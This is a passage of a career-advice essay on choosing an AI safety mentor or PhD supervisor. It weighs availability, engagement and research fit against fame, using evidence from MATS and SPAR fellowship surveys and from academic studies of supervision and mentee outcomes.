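# Choosing an AI safety mentor: availability, engagement and research fit against fame

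## What does the advice say, and how do applicants come to choose a mentor?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Newcomers commonly learn it under a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides their project. Some find a mentor through a fellowship, a programme of a few months that pairs newcomers with researchers. Others take a PhD under a supervisor (in the United States, an advisor), the academic responsible for a student's research. Programme staff and former participants often tell these newcomers, the mentees, to give less weight to a mentor's fame and more to how much time the mentor has, how closely the mentor follows the work, and whether the research suits them.

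How much room an applicant has to act on this depends on the setting, because fellowships and universities match people in different ways.

### How MATS, SPAR and universities match people

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its Winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, at 40 hours a week, though MATS planned its autumn 2026 cohort for 10 weeks. Fellows can then apply to stay for another 6 or 12 months, so their choice of mentor can shape up to 15 months of work. To get an extension, they need a strong project and their mentors' endorsement. About 80% of recent applicants for an extension got one, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

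Applicants to MATS choose among streams, each made up of a mentor or mentoring team and their fellows. They first submit a general application to one or more of seven broad tracks, such as Theory or Policy & Governance. Those who pass that stage apply to particular streams and rank them, though in the Empirical track they must first pass one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to work with. A final matching process combines the two sets of rankings and produces a single offer for each successful applicant. Applicants can apply to as many streams as they like, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. MATS says it accepts about 4–7% of applicants.

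So an applicant wanted by three streams never gets to compare three offers. Applicants choose through their ranking, which MATS asks for before the mentors start interviewing.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program that lasts three months and takes 5 to 20 hours of a mentee's week. Applicants apply directly to projects that mentors propose, instead of being matched centrally as in MATS. Each mentor alone decides what to ask applicants and whom to accept, and may accept nobody. The Spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Mentors reviewed applications as they came in, and SPAR warned that popular projects fill up fast. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow, so newcomers won't have heard of many of them.

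In some departments, PhD applicants need an academic to agree to supervise them before the university will admit them. In others, a committee admits students first and they choose a supervisor later, sometimes after trying several research groups. The commitment lasts years rather than months, and changing supervisors halfway through sets a student back far more than finishing a disappointing SPAR project.

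### Five meanings of "a good mentor"

People who recommend a mentor as "good" may mean any of several qualities, and a mentor can have some without the others. The most useful breakdown is in *Picking mentors for research programmes*, in which a participant in MATS's summer 2023 cohort listed how mentors there had differed.

Availability is how much time a mentor gives a mentee and how quickly the mentor replies. Some mentors in that cohort came into the office regularly, while others almost never did although they lived in the area. The writer's own team had a mentor on another continent and still thought it was not in the bottom quarter for mentoring time. MATS now tells fellows to expect at least one hour of meetings a week, plus messages, and says that support varies by mentor and project. At SPAR, a mentor commits 2 to 10 hours a week. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 309 mentees on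 80 projects in the Fall 2025 round, just under four per project. A mentor who split those hours evenly among four mentees would give each between half an hour and two and a half hours a week.

Engagement is how closely the mentor follows the work, for instance by reading drafts and commenting in detail. A mentor can attend every weekly meeting without reading the drafts.

Research fit covers the topic, the skills and the way of working. The same former participant described some mentors who wanted engineers to implement their experiments, some who wanted something like research assistants, and others who wanted people to find their own line of research. Some fellows wavered at the start because they had expected direction and got none, while others were given a project that was already defined when they would have liked more freedom. The participant's rough impression was that junior mentors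 more often wanted collaborators, whereas senior mentors with developed agendas wanted people who could either execute experiments or work independently. If so, applicants choosing between junior and senior mentors also tend to be choosing between different kinds of work.

Research skill is the quality of the mentor's own work, and the mentor's time and manner limit how much a mentee can learn from it. Fame is name recognition, whether the mentor's or their employer's. It deserves attention mainly because it often follows from research skill, but it also comes from working at a famous laboratory or having a large online following. One commenter on *Picking mentors for research programmes* thought that applicants weigh research expertise against mentoring ability quite sensibly but "probably overvalue connections and status". The commenter advised generally ignoring status unless excellent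 research had earned it.

### What SPAR tells applicants

SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the plainest official version of the advice, telling applicants that "matching your skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile". The sentence appears under the heading "Apply to less competitive projects", just after SPAR explains that high-profile mentors and prestigious organisations usually draw more applicants. SPAR adds that people excited about such projects should apply to them but not rely on them alone.

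Applications are spread unevenly across projects. In Fall 2025, the most popular SPAR project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR does not give the number of places on either, but if the most popular project took four people, about the average for that round, it would have accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants.

SPAR also reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

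Sending more applications surely explains part of this difference, but people who send eight may also differ from people who send one. They may have more free time, broader skills, or fewer fixed ideas about whom they want to work with. A rough calculation suggests that the groups, or their applications, do differ. If every application had the same independent chance of success, p, someone who sent n applications would get at least one place with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Using the middle of each band for n gives a p of about 9% for the 13% group and about 5% for the other two. People who sent fewer applications did better per application, perhaps because they wrote more carefully or picked the projects that suited them best. An eighth application is probably worth sending, though it will add less than the first.

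In these figures, applicants who spread their applications more widely are more likely to get a place somewhere, and competition for places varies enormously between projects. The figures do not compare famous mentors with lesser-known ones.

An applicant who wrote about several fellowship applications for 2025 and 2026 also recommended applying to about five SPAR projects and not picking only those with famous mentors. The applicant had applied to five SPAR projects in Fall 2025, which took about eight hours plus an hour of interviews, and eventually got a place. Applying to MATS took about 22 hours and led to one work test, from a mentor the applicant had not applied to, but no offer. The applicant based the SPAR advice on acceptance rates and did not compare how well famous and less famous mentors taught.

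### Two arguments in one piece of advice

Much of the advice against chasing fame mixes two separate arguments. One is that less famous mentors are easier to get. The other is that they are likely to be better mentors, because they have more time and follow the work more closely.

The odds argument is sound, but it doesn't show that lesser-known mentors teach better, because it would hold even if famous mentors were the better teachers. Suppose an applicant would gain twice as much from a famous mentor as from an unknown one, but has a 2% chance of being accepted by the famous mentor and a 20% chance of being accepted by the unknown one. An hour spent applying to the unknown mentor would still have five times the expected benefit.

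The difference matters most when an applicant is choosing between offers. Once someone has offers from two SPAR mentors, the odds are irrelevant and only the teaching argument can favour the less famous one. MATS doesn't limit the number of streams, so an applicant can improve their odds by adding a less crowded stream without giving up a famous one, though this takes a few more hours of writing. Which of the two to rank higher depends on what each mentor would be like to work with.

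The advice on research fit also makes two kinds of claim. SPAR's advice to apply where your skills match is about getting accepted, since mentors often want very specific expertise and brilliant applicants without it may not get in. SPAR's claim that fit matters more than the mentor's profile sounds broader, but SPAR supports it only with the assurance that any of its projects offers valuable experience. SPAR may well be right, but it also has its own reason to spread applicants around, because it has more than 100 projects to fill.

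The argument about teaching comes from other sources. *Picking mentors for research programmes*, written by a former participant, warned applicants that mentors "will have been selected far more for their research than for their mentoring". One of the programme's most junior mentors replied to the post, offering to do things like code review that some senior mentors might be too busy for. Both had seen the programme from inside, and their comments are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they are still impressions. MATS's surveys of its fellows give a better test of whether mentors' time makes a difference.

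### Why mentors' time is scarce

The teaching argument depends on good mentors being short of time, and there is fairly direct evidence that they are. For MATS, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field in the last quarter of 2025. They described many talented juniors arriving and too few senior people able to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before supervision gets worse, and money does not remove this limit. Organisations respond by hiring mainly people who need little supervision, which leaves much of the training to fellowships.

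*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material collected in late April, put the number of people expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. It too found that experienced researchers who could mentor them were scarce. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a substantial bottleneck in research management, the work of helping researchers plan and unblock their projects. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly, which reduces mentors' workload somewhat. The three accounts are only partly independent, because the review leans heavily on Teichman's interviews and 80,000 Hours was reporting a conversation with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director. Teichman presents a synthesis of impressions rather than a measurement.

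Teichman's interviews also give a reason to choose a well-known mentor. Because employers need to avoid hiring mistakes, they rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from someone they trust, and an evaluation from a known AI safety researcher carries substantial weight. But the employers wanted calibrated judgements of a person's research taste, speed and independence, which a mentor who has barely seen the work cannot give.

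The field has plenty of volunteer mentors but too few whose research and supervision it trusts, and those few have limited time. For its Winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted about 223 fellows when the programme expected to take 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

MATS's account of how it chose among the 87 mentor applicants is the best evidence on whether mentoring ability counts. Twelve outside advisors from safety non-profits, AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmakers scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and took some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It said it wanted expert opinion on research directions, a range of perspectives, and information about how good people are at mentoring. The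 application form asked about mentoring experience, and the advisors could also draw on whatever they knew.

But the advisors gave one overall score, so a brilliant researcher could easily score well despite being indifferent to students. MATS also had ratings of returning mentors from their fellows and from research managers, and says it used these to decide how many fellows each accepted mentor should get. New mentors had no such ratings. MATS also accepted one person who came forward after it had expected to finish choosing, because the applicant was "very prominent in the field". The complaint that mentors get in for their research is therefore slightly overstated for that round. A place on the MATS list was good evidence that experts respected a mentor's work, but weak evidence of how well a first-time mentor would supervise fellows.

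## Did MATS fellows gain more from mentors who gave them more time?

MATS fellows probably did gain more from mentors who gave them more time. MATS reached that conclusion from a survey of its alumni, and fellows' written comments mostly support it. But MATS has not published figures that compare mentors' hours with fellows' ratings, and some of the mentors its alumni valued most worked at the best-known AI companies.

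### What alumni said about their mentors

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. They rated each part of the programme, and 72% of respondents called mentorship either the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value.

MATS reported that the mentors who provided less value generally had very limited time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Those who provided the most value had more time and more experience, and included several safety researchers at "scaling labs", the companies that train the largest AI models.

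This is the most direct evidence MATS has published that a mentor's availability matters. An applicant who learns that a mentor will have almost no time has a good reason to rank that mentor lower. The finding is no reason to avoid well-known mentors in general, since some of them evidently had the time. Experience also counted in a mentor's favour, and established researchers have usually had more chances to gain it. However, MATS does not say how many of the less valuable mentors were researchers from the large companies, so its finding doesn't show that those researchers were better mentors than anyone else.

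MATS reports this finding in two sentences, without numbers, and doesn't explain how it judged a mentor's time or how large the difference was. It also doesn't separate time from experience, so readers can't tell whether a veteran with one hour a week helps fellows more than a novice with five, which is roughly the choice some applicants face. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and I expect those who did liked the programme more than those who didn't.

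### Two hours a week

The next cohort gave more precise answers, while the programme was still fresh in their minds. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes 63 fellows who did ten weeks of research between January and March 2024, 56 of whom completed a survey at the end.

Fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The mean was 3.0 hours, so some fellows got far more time than others. If half got two hours or less, the other half must have averaged at least four.

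Fellows rated mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of MATS, so few of them can have felt neglected. Even if everyone in the half who got more hours with their mentors had given a 10, the other half would still have averaged about 6.

The written comments show more clearly how the mentors differed. One fellow who got little or no value from mentorship had an encouraging mentor who knew the project only in outline. The fellow enjoyed the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved, and got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. A second fellow, who got a small amount of value, had a remote mentor. In the last two or three weeks they met once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly for progress updates, and the mentor gave almost no help by message.

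Some fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS. One had a mentor who read their updates daily, answered questions, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another called their mentor "exceptionally responsive to questions". A third mainly praised the mentor's judgement about which research directions to pursue, and thought their own work would have been far less valuable without it.

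Some comments suggest that a mentor's value depended on more than hours. One fellow, who got only a small amount of value, had a mentor who wanted them to code without asking about the larger purpose. The fellow realised this too late, and more meetings might not have solved this problem of research fit. Another wished their mentor had had more time but found the time she did give extremely valuable. A third got a great deal from talking to a mentor over video, so distance alone didn't stop a mentor from being useful.

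MATS selected these comments as representative, and there are too few to tally meaningfully. The hours are estimates, and fellows who liked their mentors may have remembered more contact. Mentors may also have spent more time on projects that were already going well. Fellows probably differed from the start, because mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and the most selective mentors could pick stronger applicants. Their fellows' success is therefore partly the result of selection.

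### More hours did not mean closer attention

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports on 60 fellows with 15 mentors from the previous cohort. Its survey asked about availability and engagement separately. About half of the fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the research, while the other half said their mentor engaged more with the details of how to carry it out. The mentors also fell roughly into two groups by weekly hours, but those who spent more time were not, on the whole, the ones who went into more detail.

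With only 15 mentors, a moderate connection could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, applicants can't safely infer whether a mentor will look at their code from whether that mentor offers one hour a week or three.

Fellows in that cohort also estimated how much of MATS's value came from their mentor, and 61% put it at half or more. One who put it above 90% credited the time spent talking through the research, when the mentor noticed slight misconceptions. Another, who put it at 70%, said their mentor gave them a lot of time and showed them how he thought about research. A fellow who put it at 20% had a mentor who made introductions and reviewed the paper but mostly listened.

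Many fellows who attributed a low percentage of the programme's value to their mentor still reviewed that mentor warmly. They gave a low figure because they had gained so much from other people in the programme. Fellows who attributed more of the value to their mentor were more likely to have started the programme worried about their publication record and ended it without that worry. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that mentors were especially valuable to people who managed to publish, but people whose papers succeeded may also have given their mentors more of the credit.

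### Well-known mentors in 2025 and 2026

MATS's more recent figures are even less help in comparing mentors. MATS reports that participants in its summer 2025 programme rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. Those ratings cover the whole programme, and they vary little because at least half are the maximum. In *Applying to MATS*, MATS (2026) told applicants that mentors' styles vary, but it did not report which styles fellows preferred.

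Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS also uses its ratings of returning mentors to decide whether to keep those its advisors rank in the middle. But MATS has not published a comparison of famous and less famous mentors.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, a well-known mentor, gives an unusually full account of his routine on his website. He has mentored MATS fellows since at least winter 2022–23. He describes a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each fellow, a weekly team lunch, and occasional meetings with his co-mentor, Alex Cloud of Anthropic.

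One of their fellows from early 2026 described the same arrangement in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026). Every Thursday the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments and plan the next ones. The fellow found the feedback precise and very valuable, and strongly recommended the programme.

But with a week between meetings, the fellow sometimes learned on a Thursday that a full day's work had never had a chance of succeeding. A quick exchange earlier in the week might have prevented this. Mentors were often free only at odd moments between meetings, so the fellow advised others to answer a mentor's message as soon as it arrived. This is one satisfied person's account, but it shows that a busy, well-known mentor can still be a good one if the meetings are regular and the mentor pays close attention in them.

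### What research managers can take over

Research management at MATS began as a trial in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. MATS had found that mentors often had only one or two hours a week for technical conversation. A staff member met each fellow weekly, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and sent him a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins. MATS then made research management its main form of staff support for the winter cohort. Of the fellows who completed that cohort's final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

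In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes working as a research manager in London in 2025. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or helping with applications. In the meetings they set goals, talked through experiments and prepared for the fellow's next conversation with the mentor.

Another research manager separates the mentor's role from the manager's more sharply in *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*. By default, mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, while the manager helps with everything else, from career plans to sleep. Thirty minutes is half the minimum that MATS now tells fellows to expect, so that minimum may not reliably predict how much time a particular mentor will offer.

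Fellows liked the service. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, the median fellow estimated that it had helped them accomplish 10% more and gain ten productive hours over the ten weeks. The median fellow would have wanted a $1,000 grant to give it up, and the median mentor would have wanted $3,000.

Daniel Filan, writing as a senior research manager at MATS, gave a later average estimate of 18% more work done with a manager's help. He pointed out that if a manager looks after about six fellows, this adds up to roughly one extra fellow's output (6 × 18% = 108%). He thought it plausible but not obvious that the estimates could be taken at face value. A former fellow commented that their manager had more than doubled their productivity. People are not very good at guessing how much they would have done without help, so I trust the direction of these estimates more than their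 size.

MATS has mostly asked whether mentors with more time could replace a research manager's help, rather than whether a good research manager could make up for a mentor with no time. In summer 2023, it asked fellows who had used an earlier, optional coaching service how much of that help their mentor could have given if the mentor had had time. Half said some of it, 35% said little or none, and 15% said nearly all. In the same survey, 55% thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked.

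All the mentors in the winter cohort who answered said they could have provided some of the value of research management, but 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done the job better.

So research managers do useful work that busy mentors would otherwise leave undone, but they aren't a substitute for the mentor. Holmes says that research guidance comes primarily from mentors, although managers can occasionally provide it, and 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. A manager can help a fellow plan the week and bring the right questions to a short meeting, but judging whether an experiment is worth running takes someone who knows the subject.

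Research managers can also help fellows get more from their mentors. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on fellows' feedback. The fellows might not have asked for this themselves, because mentors evaluate them for the extension and some fellows are reluctant to admit that anything is wrong.

Mentors usually step back during the extension, so it partly tests how well research managers can make up for less time with a mentor. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS reviewed the April to July 2024 extension, which had 36 fellows, and found research management more helpful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved and fellows had to be more independent. However, some junior fellows were unsure how to use their manager, and the evidence came from only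 16 responses to one survey and 18 to a later round of surveys and interviews.

### How much fellows learned from each other

Alumni valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. In the survey of the first four programmes, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. In winter 2023–24, half of the fellows who did not rank mentorship first ranked their peers first.

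Part of this is companionship, but peers also give some of the help a mentor would. One fellow in summer 2023 said that people spent all day telling each other which approaches would fail and what to read, and guessed that this had made their research iteration three times faster. The fellow who worked with Turner and Cloud avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned at dinner that people elsewhere were already pursuing the same ideas. A mentor might have known this too, but the fellow would have had to wait until Thursday to hear it from them.

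A busy mentor therefore probably hurts a MATS fellow less than it would hurt someone working alone. SPAR's remote mentees have fewer chances to get informal advice over dinner. PhD students may have colleagues nearby, but they seldom have a research manager, and one MATS fellow wrote that they would have liked one during their PhD. MATS's surveys may so understate how much a mentor's own time matters to SPAR mentees and PhD students.

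## What is known about busy and successful PhD supervisors?

PhD students who see more of their supervisors tend to be happier with their PhDs. In the natural sciences, people whose mentors ran big groups or published a lot have been less likely to train researchers of their own. Among those who did train researchers, though, people from big groups had more successful careers than people from small ones. Almost none of this evidence comes from AI safety, and the largest studies measure success by academic careers, while much AI safety work happens outside universities.

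### What AI safety PhD students advised

In November 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers to the field, hosted a panel of four PhD students. One of them, Stephen Casper, thought applicants could focus too much on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on AI safety and too little on finding a good one. He said many academics who study neural networks or AI policy do relevant work without calling it safety, and their papers may differ from safety papers mainly in how they frame the problem. He also thought applicants paid too little attention to the other people in the lab.

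Casper was willing to give up some research fit for a better supervisor, which is different from giving up fame. Another panellist, Lewis Hammond, recommended that undergraduates work with "good, important advisors" even if the project had nothing to do with safety, because they need a strong record to get into a competitive master's or PhD programme.

Hammond also warned that in a lab with a busy or high-profile professor, the postdocs may do most of the supervising. He wished he had talked to the postdocs before choosing his own lab. A student who joins for the professor's name may still get excellent supervision, but from a postdoc they hadn't heard of.

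The best reason to want a leading researcher as a supervisor is their judgement. An experienced researcher can often spot and explain a flaw in one meeting that a student might need six months of experiments to find. A student who brings a new idea every week therefore learns much faster which ideas are worth trying, but only if the leading researcher comes to the meetings. For learning to run experiments and write them up, a junior professor or postdoc with plenty of time may be just as good.

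General guides for PhD applicants describe a similar trade-off. *Ten simple rules for aspiring graduate students* (Luppi, Newton et al., 2021) says that a supervisor's standing helps students get jobs, but that senior academics may have less time for each student, especially if they run large labs. Junior academics have more at stake in a student's success and may have more time and more recent practical experience, but they may also have fewer connections and less experience of managing a lab. *Ten simple rules for choosing a PhD supervisor* (Jabre, Bannon et al., 2021) also warns that the heads of big labs generally have less time for each trainee, and adds that small labs can be isolating.

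### An hour a week

In a Nature (2025) survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students worldwide, about half said their supervisor spent less than one hour a week with them, which is less than the minimum MATS tells its fellows to expect. Of these students, 69% were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with around 82% of those who got more time.

The gap was a little smaller in the United States, where *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) puts the figures at 72% and 81%. American students who got less than an hour were also less likely to say their PhD had matched their expectations (49% against 65%). Only 43 of the 568 American respondents got more than three hours a week, too few to show whether a lot of contact is better than a moderate amount.

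Dementia Researcher's *Nature's 2025 PhD survey* reports that respondents chose to take part after seeing advertisements on Nature's website, in its publisher's other products and in emails. They may therefore not be typical. As at MATS, how much contact students have with their supervisors may also depend partly on how well the work is going, since students whose research is failing sometimes avoid their supervisors.

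Comparing countries gives another reason for caution. In the United Kingdom, 61% of respondents saw their supervisor for less than an hour a week, while in India 60% saw theirs for at least an hour, yet 76% of students were satisfied in both countries. Funding, job prospects and local customs probably affect satisfaction too much for weekly hours to explain national differences.

Many students also seem content with short meetings. Wonkhe's *Students are, in the main, satisfied* reports that 92% of research students in a 2025 British survey were happy with how much contact they had with their supervisors. If that survey and Nature's reached similar people, at least 53% of British students (61% + 92% − 100%) saw their supervisor for less than an hour a week and were happy with that.

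Nature also asked students to name the best thing their supervisor had done for them. Powell reports that 23% named support or understanding, 20% advice or guidance, and only 7% the supervisor being available. Students seem to value a supervisor's time mainly for what the supervisor does with it, though supervisors can hardly give good advice to students they never see. When asked for one piece of advice for someone considering a PhD, 20% said to choose a good supervisor or mentor and 13% said to choose the right topic, which is roughly Casper's order of priorities.

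### Frequent meetings and meaningful projects

Debray, Dewald-Wang and Ennis (2024) surveyed 129 PhD students in four departments at the University of California, Berkeley, for *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*. Students who met their supervisors one-to-one more often knew better what their supervisors expected, found the meetings more useful, felt better prepared for an academic career and were more likely to be on track to finish on time. Meeting frequency predicted nearly all the outcomes better than lab size or how knowledgeable students thought their supervisor was. However, most students thought their supervisor knew a lot, so their ratings of knowledge varied too little to predict much.

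However, students who met their supervisors more often were no more likely to have submitted a first-author paper. They also didn't feel clearly better prepared for a career outside academia, which is where many AI safety researchers work. With only 129 students, the survey could have missed moderate effects on either outcome. Only 24% of the students in the four departments responded, and all the answers come from a single point in time, so the survey can't show that the meetings caused the benefits.

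Students who had a regular slot, or who could drop in on their supervisor at any time, also met more often than those who had to schedule each meeting. Women and non-binary students who had to ask for each meeting found their supervisors less supportive and less clear about their expectations of students. A famous supervisor with a fixed weekly slot could therefore be easier to see than an obscure one who tells students to get in touch when they need to.

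Applicants also can't assume that a small lab means more attention. Students in the smallest labs, like those in the largest, saw the least of their supervisors. Debray and colleagues suggest that academics who put little into mentoring may struggle to recruit or keep students, which would leave some of them with small labs.

Other academics could partly make up for an absent supervisor. Students who rarely met their supervisor felt less prepared for academic careers, but not if they got feedback on their research from other faculty. The evidence that the feedback made the difference was weak (p = 0.078). Students who were less happy with their supervisors, and so most needed advice from others, were also less likely to get it.

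In the Berkeley survey, frequent meetings and helpful meetings tended to go together, so it doesn't show that the kind of support matters more than the time. *Approaches and tools to measure individual-level research experience, activities, and outcomes* (Joly, Gray and colleagues, 2025), a review of research careers, summarises a study by Bice and associates that comes closer to showing this. The study examined academics' productivity and the mentoring they had received as graduate students, including weekly hours with the supervisor, the number of joint projects, how often they communicated and how supportive the supervisor seemed. The hours mattered less than involvement in meaningful projects where students could take part in several aspects of the research.

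Joly and colleagues don't say how large the difference was. They also studied people who had become academics, so they would have missed students who left because their supervisors neglected them. Still, the finding fits the account of the MATS fellow whose mentor wanted code but no questions about its purpose.

The best evidence on research fit comes from a 2022 survey of 1,796 PhD students in Russia, analysed in *Choosing to succeed* (Pavliuk and Zhuchkova, 2025). Of those who answered the question, 22% reported difficulties with their supervisor. The odds of reporting difficulties were 39% lower for each standard deviation increase in how much students had relied on subject expertise when choosing. Students who had relied on it more also worried less about failing to finish. Those who had chosen a supervisor because nobody else worked on their topic had more difficulties and more worries.

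Pavliuk and Zhuchkova's measure of subject expertise combined the supervisor's knowledge of the thesis topic, shared research interests, and number of publications and conference talks. It therefore mixes research fit with a strong research record, and a well-known supervisor in the right field would score highly on both. Students who were satisfied with how often they met their supervisor had about 90% lower odds of difficulties. This figure probably overstates the effect of the meetings themselves, because students who don't get on with their supervisor are unlikely to be happy with their meetings. The benefit of choosing by expertise remained when Pavliuk and Zhuchkova accounted for satisfaction with meetings, so fit and research record seem to help beyond the time a supervisor gives.

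### Mentees of big groups and productive mentors

Surveys of current students miss those who have left and can't show how careers turn out decades later. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) tried to fill both gaps by combining a crowd-sourced record of who trained whom with a database of publications. Their data covered 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience.

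Xing and colleagues defined a mentee's group size as the mentee plus everyone else the same mentor trained who graduated within five years before or after them. Groups in the top quarter for a given graduation year counted as big, and those in the bottom quarter as small. Mentees "survived" if they trained at least one mentee of their own within 25 years of graduating, so the study included only people who had graduated by 1995.

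Mentees from big groups became less likely to stay in academia than those from small groups in all three fields, starting in the 1940s in chemistry and the 1950s in the other two. In physics in 1990, 61% of mentees from small groups stayed, compared with 33% of those from big groups, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*.

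Xing and colleagues then matched mentees from big and small groups who were similar in other ways, such as their own early publications and their mentors' citations. Mentees from big groups still had lower odds of surviving in academia, as did mentees whose mentors published more papers a year. The result for productive mentors is more relevant to fame, because publications help build a scientist's reputation.

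Xing and colleagues favour the explanation that busy mentors have little time for each mentee. They had no record of how mentors spent their time, so they looked at joint papers. In big groups, mentees who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. This is what one would expect if mentors of big groups gave their attention to only some of their mentees. But mentors may also have chosen to write with the mentees they already thought most promising, who would have done better anyway.

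Among those who stayed in academia, however, researchers from big groups trained more people, received more citations a year and were more likely to be among the most cited scientists in their field.

Selection could explain some of this. Suppose two groups take equally able students and teach them equally well, but only the best third survive in one group, compared with the best 60% in the other. The first group's survivors will be better on average, even though its students learned no more than the other group's.

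Selection among survivors can't explain everything, though. In chemistry and physics, people from big groups who graduated between 1990 and 1995 were more likely to train more than five mentees even when Xing and colleagues counted everyone who had dropped out, so a group couldn't raise its proportion merely by losing weaker members. Big groups must have either offered something useful, such as contacts or experience of how a large lab works, or attracted more ambitious students. In neuroscience, people from small groups had a slight advantage throughout.

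For chemists and physicists, then, a big group looked like a riskier choice with a better chance of an outstanding career. Xing and colleagues measured this advantage by comparing the share of the most cited scientists who came from big groups with the share expected if group size made no difference. In the 1960s, the actual share was about 35% larger than expected in chemistry and 38% larger in physics. By the early 1990s, those figures had fallen to 16% and 18%.

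The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under a new title, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*. The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) describes a larger dataset of more than 1.5 million researchers and reports the same overall pattern. NERDS, the Copenhagen research group that hosted the lead researcher, adds that the pattern holds at institutions of different prestige. The group also notes, half-jokingly, that it is fairly big but has several mentors who are not too busy. Xing and colleagues counted mentees per mentor, so their results are no reason to avoid a large lab where several available supervisors share the students.

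### Leaving academia for AI safety work

The word "survival" makes these results sound worse for an AI safety applicant than they are. The main analysis counts someone as a dropout if they finish a PhD, join an AI company's safety team, a non-profit or a government institute, and never train a student. A company researcher who mentors MATS fellows might also count as a dropout, because the database mainly records the formal training of graduate students, postdocs and research assistants.

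Xing and colleagues got similar results when they defined survival by people's publication records ten years after graduation. A company researcher who publishes papers could count as surviving under that definition, but one whose safety work stays inside the company would not.

Students of famous supervisors might even have lower survival rates partly because their supervisors' contacts help them get good jobs elsewhere. Xing and colleagues don't distinguish students who left for a job they wanted from those who gave up on research. In Nature's survey, only 52% of students named academia as the sector they would most like to work in. The survival figures matter much more for an applicant who wants to become a professor than for one who hopes to work at an AI company.

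### What students gain from eminent supervisors

Good evidence also favours eminent supervisors. Earlier research summarised by Xing and colleagues found that junior scientists who co-author papers with high-impact scientists have a lasting advantage over those who don't. People who publish in a journal with a senior mentor are more likely to lead a paper in the same journal later, particularly if the journal is prestigious. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, call it unsurprising that successful mentors tend to train successful students.

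Some of that success must come from selection, as with the most selective MATS mentors. Much of the research also looks only at students who stayed in science. Roberta Sinatra, one of Xing's co-authors, told Chemistry World that a Northwestern University study of mentors and their protégés left out mentees who never published or who quit early, though she found its results plausible and praised its controls.

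Still, students probably learn something from working closely with an excellent scientist, and a respected co-author makes other people more likely to read a newcomer's work. The AI safety employers Teichman interviewed gave substantial weight to evaluations from known researchers, so a well-known supervisor could also help students get jobs outside universities.

But the advantage in these studies comes from writing papers together, which takes some of the supervisor's attention. Xing and colleagues likewise found that mentees who had written more papers with their mentor later received more citations and trained more people. A student who joins a famous lab but never works with its head can't count on the same benefit.

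Xing and colleagues cite earlier evidence that postdoctoral mentors matter more than PhD supervisors for whether people stay in academia and how many researchers they later train. A student could therefore choose an attentive but little-known PhD supervisor and look for a more prominent postdoctoral mentor later.

The same supervisor may also be a better choice at one stage of their career than at another. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted the students each one later trained, a number closely related to other signs of success, such as publications and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. They then compared the real academic family tree with versions where they randomly reassigned students to supervisors but kept the dates and the number of students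 the same.

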